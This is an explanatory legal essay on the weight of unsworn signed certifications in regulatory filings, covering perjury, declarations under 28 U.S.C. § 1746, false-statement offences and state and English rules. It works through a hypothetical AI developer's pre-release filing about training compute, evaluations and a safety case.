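# Unsworn Signed Self-Certifications in Regulatory Filings: Legal Weight, Truthfulness and Design for AI Developers

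## What a self-certification is, and its degrees of formality

A *self-certification* is a signed statement, unchecked by any outsider, in which a regulated party tells an authority that it meets a requirement or that its filing is true. Regulators collect many of these, often without an oath. Plant managers sign them when they report what a factory discharges into a river, and inventors sign them when they apply for patents. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face similar demands for statements about how they trained and tested a model and why they think it is safe to release, so the legal effect of an unsworn signature matters.

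An unsworn certification usually carries legal weight, but under different rules from an oath. Lying under oath is perjury, and lying in an unsworn filing may be too if the document contains the required wording. Without that wording, the lie usually falls under a *false-statement offence*, a crime that involves knowingly lying to an authority and doesn't require an oath.

### The parts of a certification

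Any certification has a signer, a statement, a recipient, a form of words and some consequence if the statement is false. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certification for water-discharge permits shows all five clearly. Its text is in *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Under the rule, a "responsible corporate officer" must sign a corporation's permit application. That means a president, secretary, treasurer or vice-president in charge of a principal business function, or someone who makes policy at a similar level. A plant manager also qualifies if he or she can make the decisions that govern how the plant runs, including recommendations on major capital spending. For later reports, the officer may delegate the signature to a named person or to whoever holds a given post, but only in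 writing and with a copy to the agency. These requirements tie the signature to someone with the power to fix a problem and prevent a company from delegating it to an uninformed junior employee.

The officer certifies that staff prepared the document under the officer's direction or supervision, within a system designed to make qualified people gather and evaluate the information properly. The officer also certifies, after asking the people who run the system or collect the data, that the information is "to the best of my knowledge and belief, true, accurate, and complete". This is a more modest claim than a flat assertion that the figures are right, because it rests on the system and the officer's inquiry.

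The recipient is the director of the permit programme. The agency sets the wording, and the signer may not change it. Small changes in wording alter what the signer is responsible for. In another certification in the eCFR, the signer states that they have "personally examined" the contents and are familiar with them, which an officer who only supervised the work could not honestly sign. The EPA's text ends with an acknowledgement that false information can bring significant penalties, including fine and imprisonment for knowing violations. The warning in the other certification also covers omitting required information.

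### Four degrees of formality

Certifications differ most visibly in how formal the signing is. The four degrees of formality are listed here, each with the crime that a knowing lie would ordinarily constitute in the United States.

| Degree | What the signer does | Example | Usual crime if the signer knowingly lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Takes an oath or affirmation before a person authorised to administer it | Insurer's annual statement in Tennessee | Perjury |
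| Declaration under penalty of perjury | Signs wording that exposes the signer to prosecution for perjury, with no oath | Federal income tax return | Perjury |
| Signed statement under a warning | Signs a form with a notice that false statements are punishable, but no mention of perjury | EPA water-permit report | False-statement offence |
| Bare signed statement | Signs, with no oath, perjury wording or warning | Signed letter to a regulator | False-statement offence, where one covers the filing |

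Some areas of regulation, including insurance, still use sworn filings. In the State of Tennessee's *Annual Statement Certification*, the insurer's officers, "being duly sworn", attest that the company has kept the minimum capital required by law and that the attached accounts are full and true. The Washington State Legislature requires at least two of an insurer's officers to swear to its annual statement. The traditional form for a written sworn statement is an *affidavit*, which the signer swears before a notary or another official with power to administer oaths. The notary hears the oath but is not expected to audit the accounts.

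A declaration under penalty of perjury replaces an oath before an official with a written statement. Federal law has allowed these declarations in place of most affidavits since 1976, under 28 U.S.C. § 1746, and the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, a page from its archived manual for prosecutors, treats a false one as prosecutable perjury. The EPA certification is one row lower in the table because its signer certifies "under penalty of law", which does not mention perjury.

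English law draws these lines differently. Section 5 of the *Perjury Act 1911* makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years' imprisonment, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a statutory declaration (a formal unsworn statement, discussed below) or in a return, report, certificate or other document that an Act of Parliament authorises or requires a person to make. A false statement is *material* if it could influence the decision of the authority that receives it. The offence does not depend on a printed warning, so the signer of such a filing faces the same charge with or without one.

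Whoever drafts a certification form can choose how formal it is separately from how much the signer asserts. The Tennessee officers swear "according to the best of their information, knowledge, and belief", which is nearly the same qualification that the EPA uses. A plain signed letter stating without qualification that a tank does not leak asserts more than either of them.

### Why governments gave up routine oaths

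The move to unsworn forms began with a complaint that governments required oaths too often. In the eighteenth century the theologian William Paley observed that a pound of tea could not get from the ship to the drinker without at least half a dozen oaths. The state required an oath from a petty constable just as it did from the Chief Justice. Paley feared that swearing on so many frivolous occasions would only make oaths "cheap in the minds of the people". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Bishop of London read the passage to the House of Lords in 1833 and added that no country administered oaths with less gravity than England.

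In 1831 the Marquess of Lansdowne, moving a bill to abolish many customs and excise oaths, told the Lords that a single department of the Customs had taken 10,000 oaths in the past year and a single department of the Excise 12,000. The bill replaced them with a declaration that carried a £100 penalty for breaking it. According to Hansard, Lansdowne recalled the politician William Windham saying that he thought less of oaths once he noticed that they always needed a penalty to back them. That observation is most of the argument for the bill, because if the penalty is what makes people tell the truth, the state can keep it without requiring an oath.

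Lord Wynford supported the bill but objected that its fixed £100 penalty gave poor protection where a false declaration could gain the liar more than that. He wanted the penalty to bear some proportion to the probable gain. Lansdowne replied that the Boards of Customs and Excise thought the sum sufficient and that Parliament could raise it later. His reply did not answer the objection, which is stronger for a modern company whose filing may determine whether it can sell a product.

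The larger reform came in 1835. A later speaker in Hansard recalled that a Lords committee had concluded the previous year that the legislature had a duty to abolish all unnecessary oaths. The committee's chairman, the Duke of Richmond, introduced the bill and said that 86,000 people had to swear five times a year at the army pay office. According to Hansard, he explained that a general could draw his half-pay without an oath, but a general who had lost an arm had to swear four times a year that it was still missing.

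Parliament meant the first Act to start on 1 June 1835, but royal assent came only after that date. Merchants in the City of London also objected, because the Act abolished voluntary oaths and with them the affidavits that verified accounts sent to some of the colonies. Hansard's *Abolition of Oaths* records that Richmond went back to the Lords to have the committee reappointed. In September, Parliament replaced the Act with the *Statutory Declarations Act 1835*.

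The new Act allowed the Treasury to substitute a declaration for an oath in many offices, from the Customs to the Board of Trade. Twenty-one days after the Treasury published the change in the London Gazette, officials could no longer lawfully administer the old oath. Parliament itself made the switch for churchwardens, turnpike trustees, pawnbrokers, patent applicants and people who needed to prove a stockholder's death to the Bank of England. Colonial creditors, whose complaint had helped to reopen the matter, could now prove their debts by declaration, with the same force as sworn testimony. The Act did not replace oaths in court or the oath of allegiance.

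Section 13 of the Act barred magistrates, with a few exceptions, from administering oaths where no statute gave them jurisdiction. Magistrates had been taking affidavits on matters that no court or statute had put before them, and in 1831 the Bishop of London had complained of walls covered with sworn statements about how much of some quack medicine had been sold. These statements were also self-certifications, sworn for use as advertising. Section 18 let people make a voluntary declaration instead for honest purposes, such as proving a debt or the execution of a deed.

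A *statutory declaration* kept much of the ceremony of an oath. In the schedule to the Irish Statute Book's *Statutory Declarations Act 1835*, the signer does "solemnly and sincerely declare" the facts, "conscientiously believing the same to be true". The signer still went before a magistrate, notary or other official and paid the same fee. Anyone who wilfully and corruptly made such a declaration, knowing it to be untrue in a material particular, committed a misdemeanour. A statutory declaration falls between the top two rows of the table because it involves an official but no oath. Ireland has since gone further, and its *Criminal Justice (Perjury and Related Offences) Act 2021* punishes a false "statement of truth" made in place of a statutory declaration.

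The debates are only suggestive evidence that routine oaths had stopped working. The peers counted oaths, but nobody in the exchanges of 1831, 1833 and 1835 counted false oaths or compared returns made on oath with returns made by declaration. They did have the opinion of the revenue boards and their solicitors, who had good reason to care about fraud and still thought the revenue would be safer with fewer oaths.

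American reformers in the 1970s wanted to spare signers the trouble of finding a notary, sometimes outside business hours. Signers abroad also needed papers to prove that the foreign official had authority and that the seal was real. In the memorandum *H.R. 15531*, Cannon (1976) advised President Ford to sign the bill that became § 1746. He enclosed a letter in which the Justice Department argued that notarisation made a statement no more reliable than an express reference to the penalty of perjury did. The department cited almost twenty years of successful experience in California but gave no figures for false statements there, so this too is the judgement of practitioners.

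More recent experience supports the same conclusion. The National Center for State Courts found in *To require a notarized signature or not* (2024) that many states suspended their notary rules during the COVID-19 pandemic without complications or increased fraud. In January 2024, New York stopped requiring notarization of civil litigants' affidavits. But these examples involve court forms, and a litigant usually has an opponent with a strong incentive to expose a lie, while a regulator reading a company's filing may have no one to do that.

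### A filing to test the rules

A concrete case makes the legal questions easier to follow. Suppose that a developer of advanced AI models must file a statement with a regulator before it releases a new one, and that a senior officer signs this invented text:

> I am the chief technology officer of the developer named above and have authority to sign on its behalf. I state that:
>
> (a) the training compute of Model M was below 10^26 operations;
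>
> (b) the developer ran the evaluations named in Annex 1 on Model M, and obtained the results stated there; and
>
> (c) the remaining catastrophic risk from the release of Model M is acceptable, for the reasons in the safety case in Annex 2.
>
> Signature, name, date

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model, and several AI laws use it to set their thresholds. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Developers calculate their own totals from the size of the model and its training data, or from how long their chips ran and how fast.

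An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Results depend heavily on the set-up, because a model with better tools, more attempts or more skilful instructions may pass a test it would otherwise fail.

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer breaks that claim into narrower ones (for example, that the model lacks some dangerous skill or that safeguards would stop its misuse) and supports each with evidence.

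The officer's three claims are of different kinds. Claim (a) concerns a quantity, which is either below the threshold or not once everyone agrees on what to count. Claim (b) concerns past events, which the developer should have records of. Claim (c) is a judgement about the future, and two honest engineers with the same evidence could disagree about it. The text also omits the qualifier, used in the EPA and Tennessee forms, that the statement is true to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. The officer therefore states the compute figure as a fact, although in a large company the officer almost certainly got it from somebody else.

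As drafted, this certification is a bare signed statement. A printed line above the signature about fines and imprisonment for false statements would make it a signed statement under a warning. The words "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct" would make it one degree more formal. To make it a sworn statement, the officer would have to take an oath before a notary. Claims (a), (b) and (c) would read the same at every degree, and the regulator would have no more evidence for them.

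## Sworn statements and declarations under penalty of perjury

If the officer swore to the invented filing before a notary, or signed it under penalty of perjury, a deliberate lie in it could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1621, the general federal perjury statute. The statute covers both statements on oath and unsworn declarations, with up to five years in prison for either, but it covers an unsworn declaration only if the signer used the required wording.

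### Where the oath enters the crime

Under the United States Code's *Perjury* (2024), the chapter that contains § 1621, a person commits perjury on oath if:

1. the person has taken an oath before a competent tribunal, officer or person;
2. a law of the United States authorises an oath in that kind of case;
3. the person then states or signs something material that he or she does not believe to be true; and
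4. the person does so wilfully and contrary to the oath.

Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the signer was under oath as well as that the signer lied. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*, another page from its archived manual, the oath need not take any particular form, as long as the signer knows that he or she is under oath and has to tell the truth. But prosecutors may have to show that the person who administered the oath had the authority to do so. If the officer "swore" to the filing in front of a colleague who was not a notary, the charge could fail for that reason alone.

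A regulation can supply the legal authority for an oath. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes* traces this rule to *United States v. Hvass*, a 1958 Supreme Court decision. Without a new Act of Congress, an agency with the necessary rule-making power can therefore require a sworn filing, and anyone who lies in it can be charged with perjury.

Perjury depends on the signer's belief as well as the oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that false testimony is not perjury if it results from confusion, mistake or faulty memory. An officer who signs a wrong compute figure believing it is right does not commit perjury. Courts have written little about what "willfully" requires beyond disbelief in the statement. Some have described it as an intent to deceive, others simply as acting intentionally.

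The statement must also be false, so a misleading answer that is literally true is not perjury. In *Bronston v. United States*, a bankruptcy lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that a lawyer should respond to an evasive answer by asking a more precise question.

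That reasoning is awkward for a regulator, which asks its questions on a printed form and can't follow up on the spot. Claim (b) in the invented filing would be literally true if the developer ran every evaluation listed in Annex 1 but left one with alarming results off the list. If the form asked for every evaluation of the model, that omission would make the answer false.

A lie can be material even if it deceives nobody, since the test is whether it could influence the decision. For perjury on oath, an old rule also prevents prosecutors from proving that the statement was false by one witness's word alone. They need a second witness or trustworthy evidence that supports the first. If an engineer testified that the training run had exceeded 10^26 operations, the developer's own computing logs might provide that support.

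Perjury under § 1621 is complete once the signer presents the false statement, so a later correction does not undo it, although an almost immediate one may suggest that the signer never meant to deceive. The Congressional Research Service adds that a corporation can in theory commit perjury but that courts have rarely if ever convicted one. The threat of a perjury charge therefore falls mainly on the officer who signs.

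### How a declaration replaces the oath

Congress created the unsworn alternative and the crime that enforces it in a single Act, *Public Law 94-550* (1976). One section added § 1746 to Title 28 of the U.S. Code. Another added the second limb of § 1621, which punishes anyone who, in a declaration under penalty of perjury "as permitted under section 1746", wilfully signs as true a material matter they do not believe. The Act also added matching wording to laws on courts-martial, bankruptcy, visas and the licensing of ships' radio officers, so that a declaration could replace an oath there too.

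The second limb requires a declaration that § 1746 permits rather than an oath before a competent officer, so the details of that section matter.

The United States Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (section 1746) lets a person use an unsworn declaration, "with like force and effect", wherever a federal law, or a rule, regulation, order or requirement made under one, requires or permits a matter to be supported by a sworn written statement. The person must sign the declaration, date it and declare it true under penalty of perjury, in substantially the form that the section sets out.

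Section 1746 also applies outside courts. The FCC's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury in lieu of affidavits* (2014), a rule of the US communications regulator, allows unsworn declarations in any document that federal law or regulation would otherwise require to be sworn. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1993 appeal decision that applied § 1746 regardless of whether the underlying rule was meant to verify a document's contents or confirm who wrote it.

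"Like force and effect" means that a declaration can replace an affidavit as evidence. This often matters at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a civil dispute needs a trial. A party can defeat a motion for summary judgment by producing evidence of a real factual dispute, but an unsworn statement counts only if it complies with § 1746. In a decision published by FindLaw, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judge who had disregarded Monclova's unsworn written answers. A developer would face the same objection if it tried to resist summary judgment with a certification that didn't comply with § 1746.

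A declaration under penalty of perjury is not equivalent to an oath for every purpose. Section 1623, a separate perjury statute for court and grand jury proceedings, lets prosecutors convict someone who has made two irreconcilable statements on oath without proving which one was false. Judge Caulfield recorded in *Findings of Fact and Memorandum of Law* that Guillermo Jaramillo had signed a witness statement under penalty of perjury in place of grand jury testimony and later testified on oath in open court. The government charged him with lying in both. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, overturned his conviction in 1995. According to the Department of Justice, the court reasoned that the provision on inconsistent statements did not mention § 1746, so both statements had to be on oath. This rarely matters for a regulatory filing, which isn't part of a court case.

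Section 1746 also has three express exceptions. A declaration can't replace the oath for a deposition (testimony that lawyers take from a witness before trial), an oath of office, or an oath that the law requires someone to take before a specified official other than a notary. The last exception lets a regulator insist on a formal oath by requiring an officer to swear before a particular agency official. If the rule requires only a notarised affidavit, the officer can sign a declaration instead.

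The model wording depends on where the signer is. Inside the United States, the signer declares under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Outside it, the signer must add "under the laws of the United States of America" after "perjury", probably because an officer who signed in London without those words could claim to have had English perjury law in mind. Section 1621 itself applies to statements made in either place.

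### How far the wording can vary

The word "substantially" implies that a signer may depart slightly from the model wording. The leading case on the limits of such departures is *In re World Trade Center Disaster Site Litigation* (2013, on FindLaw), a Second Circuit appeal by people who had cleaned offices near the site after the attacks of September 2001. They claimed that toxic material had injured them, and the trial judge ordered each of them to answer written questions under oath.

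Many plaintiffs signed a weaker certification, which began "I verify that the foregoing responses are true and correct to my knowledge" and acknowledged that the signer was "subject to punishment" for any wilfully false answer. About 1,155 plaintiffs filed certifications that the judge considered defective, and about 178 more filed answers with no certification. He told their lawyers that federal procedure recognised only two ways to swear, by taking an oath before a qualified person or by using the statutory declaration of § 1746. After three extensions, he permanently dismissed the cases of the 170 plaintiffs who had still not complied, half of whom had signed the "subject to punishment" version.

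On appeal, those 85 argued that "subject to punishment" was close enough to "under penalty of perjury". The Second Circuit disagreed. It read the model declaration as requiring the signer to do three things, which are to declare, certify, verify or state; to do so under penalty of perjury; and to affirm that the matter is true and correct. The court considered replacing the perjury wording with a general reference to punishment a substantial departure from that model.

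The court's first reason was that the wording impresses on the signer the specific punishment for lying, a psychological claim for which it cited no evidence. Its second reason is much stronger. Without the wording, as the Fifth Circuit had observed in *Nissho-Iwai American Corp. v. Kline* (1988), a signer could avoid the penalties for perjury while signing deliberate falsehoods. The part of § 1621 that covers unsworn statements applies only to declarations that § 1746 permits, so a looser reading would either give litigants the evidential benefit of an oath without the risk of perjury, or make people liable for perjury when the word "perjury" had never appeared above their signatures.

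Trial courts had drawn the same distinction. In *Cooper v. Cape May County Board of Social Services* (2001), a New Jersey judge rejected a declaration that did not specifically mention perjury. In *Kersting v. United States* (1994), a judge in Hawaii accepted a document that its signer had called a certification, because it contained the phrase "under penalty of perjury" and stated that its contents were true. The Second Circuit's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, cites both with approval. A signer can therefore choose among several verbs, and *Kersting* suggests that "true" is enough without "and correct", but the document must refer to perjury.

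### A prosecution where nobody had required an oath

Section 1746 covers matters where a sworn statement is optional as well as those where it is required. In *U.S. v. Gomez-Vigil* (1991), an opinion by Judge Contie, the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a person who lied in a statement that included the perjury wording, even though no rule required that wording.

Edgar Gomez-Vigil was serving thirteen years for cocaine and marijuana offences when, without a lawyer's help, he asked for a new trial. He attached a signed and dated declaration that he could not understand English very well and that the trial court had refused him an interpreter. He also claimed that the judge, angry when the jurors asked to rehear a witness, had told them he knew the defendant was guilty. The declaration's opening mixed old and new formulas. Gomez-Vigil described himself as "first duly sworn upon oath",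 although he had not taken an oath, and also said he spoke "under the penalty of perjury".

The motion went to the same judge, who denied it and wrote in a footnote that such patently false allegations might lead to a prosecution. A grand jury indicted Gomez-Vigil a month later. At trial, two agents testified that they had spoken with him in English without trouble, and the jury heard recordings of his testimony from the drug trial. Other witnesses denied that the judge had told the jury in that earlier trial that Gomez-Vigil was guilty. Gomez-Vigil replied that another prisoner had prepared the papers and he had only signed and filed them. The jury convicted him on both counts, and he received a two-year sentence, less than half the minimum in the sentencing guidelines.

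The Department of Justice takes the case to establish that a § 1746 declaration can support a perjury charge even though the law did not require the signer to swear to it. Prosecutors used § 1623 rather than § 1621 because the declaration was part of a court case, but both statutes refer to § 1746 in the same words, so the reasoning should carry over to § 1621. However, the department describes the case law on these declarations as extremely limited.

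A regulatory filing is further from a courtroom than Gomez-Vigil's motion was. But in *Ho Sang Yim v. Barr* (2020), an immigration case, the Ninth Circuit relied on Contie's opinion for the point that declarations under the unsworn limb of § 1621 need not relate to a proceeding. The court accepted a definition of perjury that covers a knowing and material lie told under penalty of perjury where the law authorises or requires an oath. That last condition leaves some doubt about a form on which an agency prints the perjury wording when no law or regulation provides for sworn support. An agency can avoid this doubt by writing a regulation that requires either an affidavit or a declaration under § 1746.

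### State and English equivalents

A filing to a state agency under state law falls under the state's own version of these rules. California has long let people use a declaration under penalty of perjury instead of an affidavit, and the National Center for State Courts describes section 2015.5 of the California Code of Civil Procedure as similar to the federal rule. Like § 1621, California's perjury statute, as quoted by the Board of Immigration Appeals (2016), covers both people who lie after taking an oath and people who lie when certifying something under penalty of perjury where California law permits it.

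Other states have used a model statute, the Uniform Unsworn Declarations Act. By early 2024, Colorado, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Utah and Washington had adopted a form of it, according to the National Center for State Courts. The act has the three federal exceptions and adds two, for declarations that go into the land records and for oaths that help prove a will. Some states have adopted only a narrower uniform act for people who sign outside the United States. Arizona's legislature passed neither act, but the state's courts achieved much the same result through their own rules.

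New York has its own wording, which the National Center for State Courts reproduces. The signer affirms that the document is true under New York's penalties of perjury, "which may include a fine or imprisonment", and acknowledges that it may be filed in court. This names the crime, as § 1746 requires, and also states the possible punishment. The federal wording is safer on a federal form, because New York's version refers to the state's own perjury law and would invite an argument about whether the signer had accepted the risk of a federal charge.

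England's statutory declaration is more formal than a § 1746 declaration because it still involves an official. The closer English equivalent is the *statement of truth*, a signed line in which a party or witness confirms that the facts in a civil court document are true. No official takes part, and a person who signs a false one without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court. The wording above the signature matters less in an English regulatory filing, because section 5 of the Perjury Act 1911 applies regardless.

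### Four signature lines on the invented filing

Suppose a federal regulation allows the developer to support its filing with an affidavit, but the officer instead signs and dates one of these lines in California.

| Line above the signature | Mentions perjury | Affirms that the contents are true | Meets § 1746 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I certify the foregoing." | No | Not expressly | No |
| "The foregoing is true to the best of my knowledge." | No | Yes, with a qualifier | No |
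| "I certify under penalty of law that the foregoing is true." | No | Yes | No |
| "I certify under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Section 1746 accepts the verb "certify", but the verb alone does not put a statement under penalty of perjury. The line also leaves unclear what the officer is certifying, which might only be that the document is the one the company meant to send.

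"True to the best of my knowledge" fails because it does not mention perjury. The qualifier itself may not be fatal. The Second Circuit rejected the World Trade Center plaintiffs' certification because it lacked a reference to perjury, but did not object to its use of "to my knowledge". The qualifier also does not protect an officer who signs claim (a) while believing that the compute figure is false, since the statement is false with or without it.

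"Under penalty of law", the phrase in the EPA's water-permit certification, comes closest to satisfying § 1746 but fails on the Second Circuit's reasoning. The court held that a certification must be made *expressly* under penalty of perjury, and this phrase is as general as "subject to punishment". The law does punish perjury, so an officer who signed the certification could hardly claim to have expected no consequences. The officer may also still be guilty of a false-statement offence, which does not depend on § 1746.

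A certification made "under penalty of perjury" succeeds even with "certify" in place of "declare" and without the words "and correct". It would fail if the officer left out the date, and it would be open to challenge if the officer signed it in London without referring to the laws of the United States. The perjury wording would also do less for claim (c), that the remaining risk is "acceptable", than for the claims about compute and evaluation results. Prosecutors could check those two against the developer's records, but to prove perjury on claim (c), they would have to prove that the officer did not believe it.

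## Whether a signature under a printed warning counts as sworn

A printed warning above a signature does not ordinarily make a statement sworn. In the United States, someone who lies on a form with a warning usually commits a false-statement offence rather than perjury. The form satisfies a rule that calls for an oath only where a statute or a court has accepted the warning as a substitute. Still, there is a respectable argument for treating the two alike:

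1. An oath matters because it exposes a liar to punishment.
2. A signed form with a warning also exposes a liar to punishment.
3. A statement on such a form is therefore equal to a statement on oath.

The peers who attacked customs oaths in 1831 would have agreed that the penalty is what matters. But the argument leaves out which punishment a signer faces for lying and whether the signer knows about it.

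### A New York court accepts the argument

New York's highest court came close to adopting the whole argument in a drugs case. In April 1979 a state police officer named Liptak applied for a warrant to search Mark Guido's house. Liptak swore to his own affidavit, but it relied on an unsworn statement by an informant, Anthony Colarusso, who was under indictment for possessing cocaine. Colarusso wrote that he had seen boxes of marijuana in the house, perhaps 60 to 70 pounds in total. He signed below a warning that false statements were punishable as a class A misdemeanour under section 210.45 of the state's Penal Law. The police found about 130 pounds and more than $15,000 in cash.

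In *People v. Sullivan*, the defendants argued that the warrant was invalid because the state and federal constitutions both require probable cause "supported by oath or affirmation". Jasen (1982) rejected that argument for a unanimous court. Neither constitution prescribes a form of oath, and in his view it is enough that the signer learns that a knowing lie is a crime and then voluntarily accepts the risk of prosecution. He called a statement with such a warning "practically as well as theoretically, no different than a statement under oath". He also thought a warning might prevent more deliberate lies than a mechanical ceremony before a notary, though he offered no evidence.

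Jasen's reasoning requires the signer to know about the punishment and accept it, not just be exposed to it. The three-step argument lacks this condition, so it would make almost every important statement to the federal government a sworn one.

### A federal crime that needs no oath or warning

The main federal false-statement offence is 18 U.S.C. § 1001. A person commits it if:

1. the person makes a false statement, uses a document that he or she knows contains one, or conceals a fact by a trick, scheme or device;
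2. the statement or fact is material;
3. the person acts knowingly and wilfully; and
4. the matter falls within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the federal government.

The maximum prison sentence is five years, the same as for perjury under § 1621, but rises to eight in cases involving terrorism or certain sex crimes. The offence requires no oath, warning or signature. An executive who knowingly emails a false compute figure to a federal regulator could go to prison for as long as one who swears to the figure before a notary.

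In federal law, exposure to punishment cannot by itself make a statement sworn. If it could, that email would be sworn, Congress would have had little reason to require perjury wording in § 1746, and the Second Circuit could have accepted "subject to punishment" from the World Trade Center plaintiffs.

The two crimes usually carry the same maximum penalty, but they differ in proof and scope. The old rule against proving falsity by one witness's word alone applies to perjury on oath but not to § 1001. Section 1001 also covers concealment, which the perjury statute does not mention. But it exempts what a party or its lawyer submits to a judge in a court case, so perjury wording matters more there. That exemption rarely affects a regulatory filing, and prosecutors may well find § 1001 the easier charge.

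### How states punish a lie on a form with a warning

Many states have an offence designed for forms with warnings. It comes from the Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the code in 1962. In the foreword to *Model Penal Code* (1985), the institute's director, Herbert Wechsler, counted thirty-four new criminal codes that the draft had at least partly influenced.

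Under the Model Penal Code, perjury is a third-degree felony limited to material lies told on oath, or on an equivalent affirmation, in an official proceeding. Section 241.3, on "unsworn falsification to authorities", covers written lies told without an oath. A person who makes a written false statement that they don't believe, in order to mislead a public servant, commits a misdemeanour. Making such a statement on a form bearing a legally authorised notice that false statements are punishable is only a petty misdemeanour, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove an aim to mislead anybody. The warning therefore makes a lie easier to punish, but the offence is still much less serious than perjury.

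States that borrowed this section differ on which lie they punish more severely. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Unsworn falsification to authorities* follows the Model Penal Code in treating a lie meant to mislead an official as the more serious offence, a second-degree misdemeanour, and a lie on a form with a warning as a third-degree misdemeanour. A 2006 amendment added a minimum fine of $1,000 for either conviction. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Unsworn falsification to authorities* (2017) reverses the order, making a lie on a form with a warning a fourth-degree crime and a lie meant to mislead an official a disorderly persons offence, the state's term for a minor offence.

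Neither statute gives a reason for its ranking. Pennsylvania's makes sense if a lie is serious because the liar means to deceive an official, and New Jersey's makes sense if it is worse to lie after an explicit warning.

The maximum prison terms below are for an ordinary first offence.

| Jurisdiction | Perjury, at its most serious | Lie on a form with an authorised warning | Written lie without a warning |
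|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | 5 years | 5 years, under § 1001 | 5 years, under § 1001 |
| Model Penal Code | 5 years | 30 days | 1 year, if meant to mislead an official |
| New Jersey | 5 years | 18 months | 6 months, if meant to mislead an official |
| Pennsylvania | 7 years | 1 year | 2 years, if meant to mislead an official |
| New York | 7 years | 364 days | 364 days, if the liar knows a public office will file it |

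Some states give the same grade to a lie on a form with a warning and a lie meant to deceive an official. Under the New Hampshire Criminal Code's *Unsworn Falsification*, both are misdemeanours. The state's *False Swearing* section makes many lies on oath misdemeanours too, which is about as close as a state criminal code comes to treating sworn and unsworn lies alike. The Montana Code Annotated's *Unsworn falsification to authorities* requires a purpose to mislead a public servant, so a printed warning is not part of the offence.

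Despite what Jasen wrote, New York's legislature treats a signature under a printed warning differently from an oath. Under section 210.45 of the Penal Law, *Making a punishable false written statement*, lying on a form that carries a warning is a class A misdemeanour. Someone who swears to a material lie in a document that the law requires to be sworn, intending to mislead an official, commits second-degree perjury, a felony with a maximum sentence of four years. Prosecutors do not always need the warning. Under *Offering a false instrument for filing in the second degree*, anyone who gives a public office a document they know contains a false statement, knowing or believing that the office will file it, commits a class A misdemeanour.

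### When a printed warning has no legal force

In states whose offence requires an "authorized" notice, an agency can't create criminal liability just by printing one. Cory Wagner applied for a job with the sheriff's department in Rensselaer County, New York, on a form that carried a section 210.45 warning. Prosecutors charged him with five counts of lying on it, alleging among other things that he had hidden an arrest and an order of protection. In *People v Wagner*, Maier (2018) dismissed every count because the prosecutors had cited no law authorising the notice on a job application and the judge's own search found none.

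Maier quoted a legal commentary explaining that, without the requirement, anyone could attach the notice to any document and expose whoever signed it to prosecution. For example, a landlord could put the notice on a rental application, and a tenant who exaggerated her income might face a criminal charge.

The same defect led to the reversal of a conviction in New Hampshire. John Stowe told police in the town of Derry that a tractor he had bought on credit had disappeared from his lawn, and he signed a police form that warned of punishment for unsworn falsification. A co-worker later told police where the tractor was, and a jury convicted Stowe of making a false report and of unsworn falsification. Lynn (2011), in *State v. Stowe*, reversed the second conviction because, as the prosecution agreed, no law authorised town police to create such a form. The false-report conviction stood because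 that offence did not depend on the notice.

A legislature can solve this problem in several ways. A New Hampshire motor-vehicle law, *Applications* (2009), prescribes the warning's exact words. In 2016 the state also deemed the warning authorised on any form that a state agency had adopted through formal rule-making or was using before that year. That change does not obviously help a town police department. The Maine Criminal Code's *Unsworn falsification* allows a regulation to authorise the warning, but the warning must appear "conspicuously" on the form.

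A state regulator that wants to rely on one of these offences, whether for liquor licences or AI safety filings, should therefore make sure it has legal authority to include the warning before it prints the form. This matters less for federal agencies, because § 1001 applies to a lie with or without a warning.

### What the warning adds

State laws such as New York's section 210.45 make a false statement an offence only if the form carries an authorised warning. Section 1001 has no such requirement, but a warning still notifies the signer and gives the prosecutor evidence if the statement turns out to be a lie.

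That evidence has mattered more since 2014, when the Justice Department accepted that "willfully" in § 1001 requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An officer who signed just below a warning that cites § 1001 would struggle to claim ignorance of the law. The warning would not help prove that the officer knew the compute figure was wrong, so the prosecutor would need emails, logs or a witness for that.

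The signer also has to see the warning. In *People v. Coldiron* (1974), New York's Appellate Term accepted a criminal complaint even though the notice was not above the signature, but conceded that it would be better there. That ruling fits poorly with Jasen's later account, in which the signer is first alerted to the consequences and then accepts them. If the signer can overlook the notice, the document may satisfy the statute without giving the assurance that Jasen thought made it as good as an oath.

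The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Perjury and Other Official Falsification Offenses* (2022) proposed a new offence that addressed unread warnings. The prosecutor would have had to prove that the signer should have been aware of a substantial risk that the document carried a warning, and that failing to notice was a gross lapse. The commission thought that an applicant for a driver's licence should expect a warning about false statements, but that someone filling in a long opinion survey for the public works department need not. An executive signing a certification to a regulator would presumably be in the same position as the licence applicant. Congress blocked the wider code in 2023, so the proposal never became law.

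### How far New York's equivalence extends

New York most clearly accepts a signature under a printed warning in criminal complaints, because the legislature expressly allows it. Under the state's Criminal Procedure Law, the warning and the complainant's signature together count as a valid verification. A judge may still direct the complainant to verify the complaint in another way the law lists, such as by swearing before a notary.

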